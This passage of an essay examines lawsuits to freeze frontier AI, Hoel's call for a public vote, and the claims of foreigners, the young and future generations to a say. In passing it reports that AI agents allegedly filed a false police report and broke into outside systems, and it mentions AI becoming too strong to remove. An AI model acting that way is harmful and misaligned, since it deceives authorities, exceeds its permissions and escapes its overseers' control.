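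Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists harm that AI agents have allegedly already done, such as sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The executives' statements are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, but weak evidence of its size. Amodei's 25 per cent was a personal guess about the future of AI as a whole, not an assessment of Anthropic's next model.

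Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. No statute plainly forbids either, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies are violating public policy and creating a public nuisance.

The advocacy groups must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. A case about human extinction may therefore depend on how the groups used their staff time. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suing before a disaster happens.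 No court had ruled by mid-November.

A court is a better check than an official acting in secret, because a judge has to hear both sides and give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. But the judge would hear from four non-profits and five companies, not from patients who might need the technology or people abroad who might die from it. An order would also leave other developers free to continue, and somebody would have to define "more capable".

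The plaintiffs do not expect the court to do everything. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says a pause needs clear definitions and government inspections, and his organisation wants the new Congress to begin with a freeze, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*.

Florida has separately asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. All four companies are also being sued for refusing to stop.

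### Hoel's call for a vote

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants voters and their representatives to take the decision away from the companies. In an essay for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective (2026), he compares Americans to the passengers of United Airlines Flight 93, who voted on 11 September 2001 before they attacked the hijackers. Hoel had been sceptical about AI's abilities, but he changed his mind after AI solved famous mathematical problems over the summer and AI agents broke into outside systems.

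Hoel also recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. That figure comes from an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, later said there was never any such chance. The story is still a useful comparison, because Hoel and most people at the AI companies put the risk of extinction from AI far higher than three in a million.

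The passengers knew that the hijackers meant to kill them, but voters would have to judge a disputed danger. Hoel therefore makes a better case about who should decide than about what to decide. The June poll suggests that voters who took control might choose to continue developing AI, perhaps under stricter rules. The passengers could also consult most of the people whose lives were at stake, while American voters would be deciding for the rest of the world.

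### People without a vote

Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if they alone decided how much AI risk to accept, most of the people exposed to it would have no say. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say, then almost everyone in the world should vote on almost everything. That sounds absurd for road repairs but reasonable for a risk of extinction. The same principle applies to halting AI development, since a treaty that denied chips to non-members, or allowed strikes on their data centres, would restrict people whose governments had never agreed to it.

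Treaties are the usual substitute for a world vote, but many of the governments that sign them were never freely elected. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery for a Global Assembly on climate change. A similar assembly on AI could at least hear from people whose governments don't represent them, though it would have no power to enforce its conclusions.

Nearly a third of the world's people are under 18. Their parents may vote with them in mind, but older voters can have different interests in the timing of a launch. Courts sometimes protect the young. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it postponed too much of the burden until after 2030, when much harsher restrictions might be needed. The judges treated the young complainants' future freedom as something the law already had to protect.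 A lawyer could use this reasoning against a reckless launch, or against a halt that subjected the next generation to permanent inspections.

People who do not yet exist cannot vote or sue. Large policies also change who is born, as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A person born during a halt might never have existed without it, so it is hard to say that the halt made them worse off. If a launch killed everyone, there would be no later generation to complain. One can still think it wrong to end humanity or leave it under a tyranny, but it is difficult to describe that wrong as a violation of anyone's rights.

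Hoel quotes Thomas Paine, who wrote in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be free to act for itself. Supporters of AI could cite this against a permanent ban, although later legislators could repeal one if they still had the power. They could not undo human extinction, or remove an AI system or enforcement agency that had become too strong for them. Paine's principle therefore favours controls that each new legislature must renew, and counts against any AI launch or treaty that would leave later generations without a choice.
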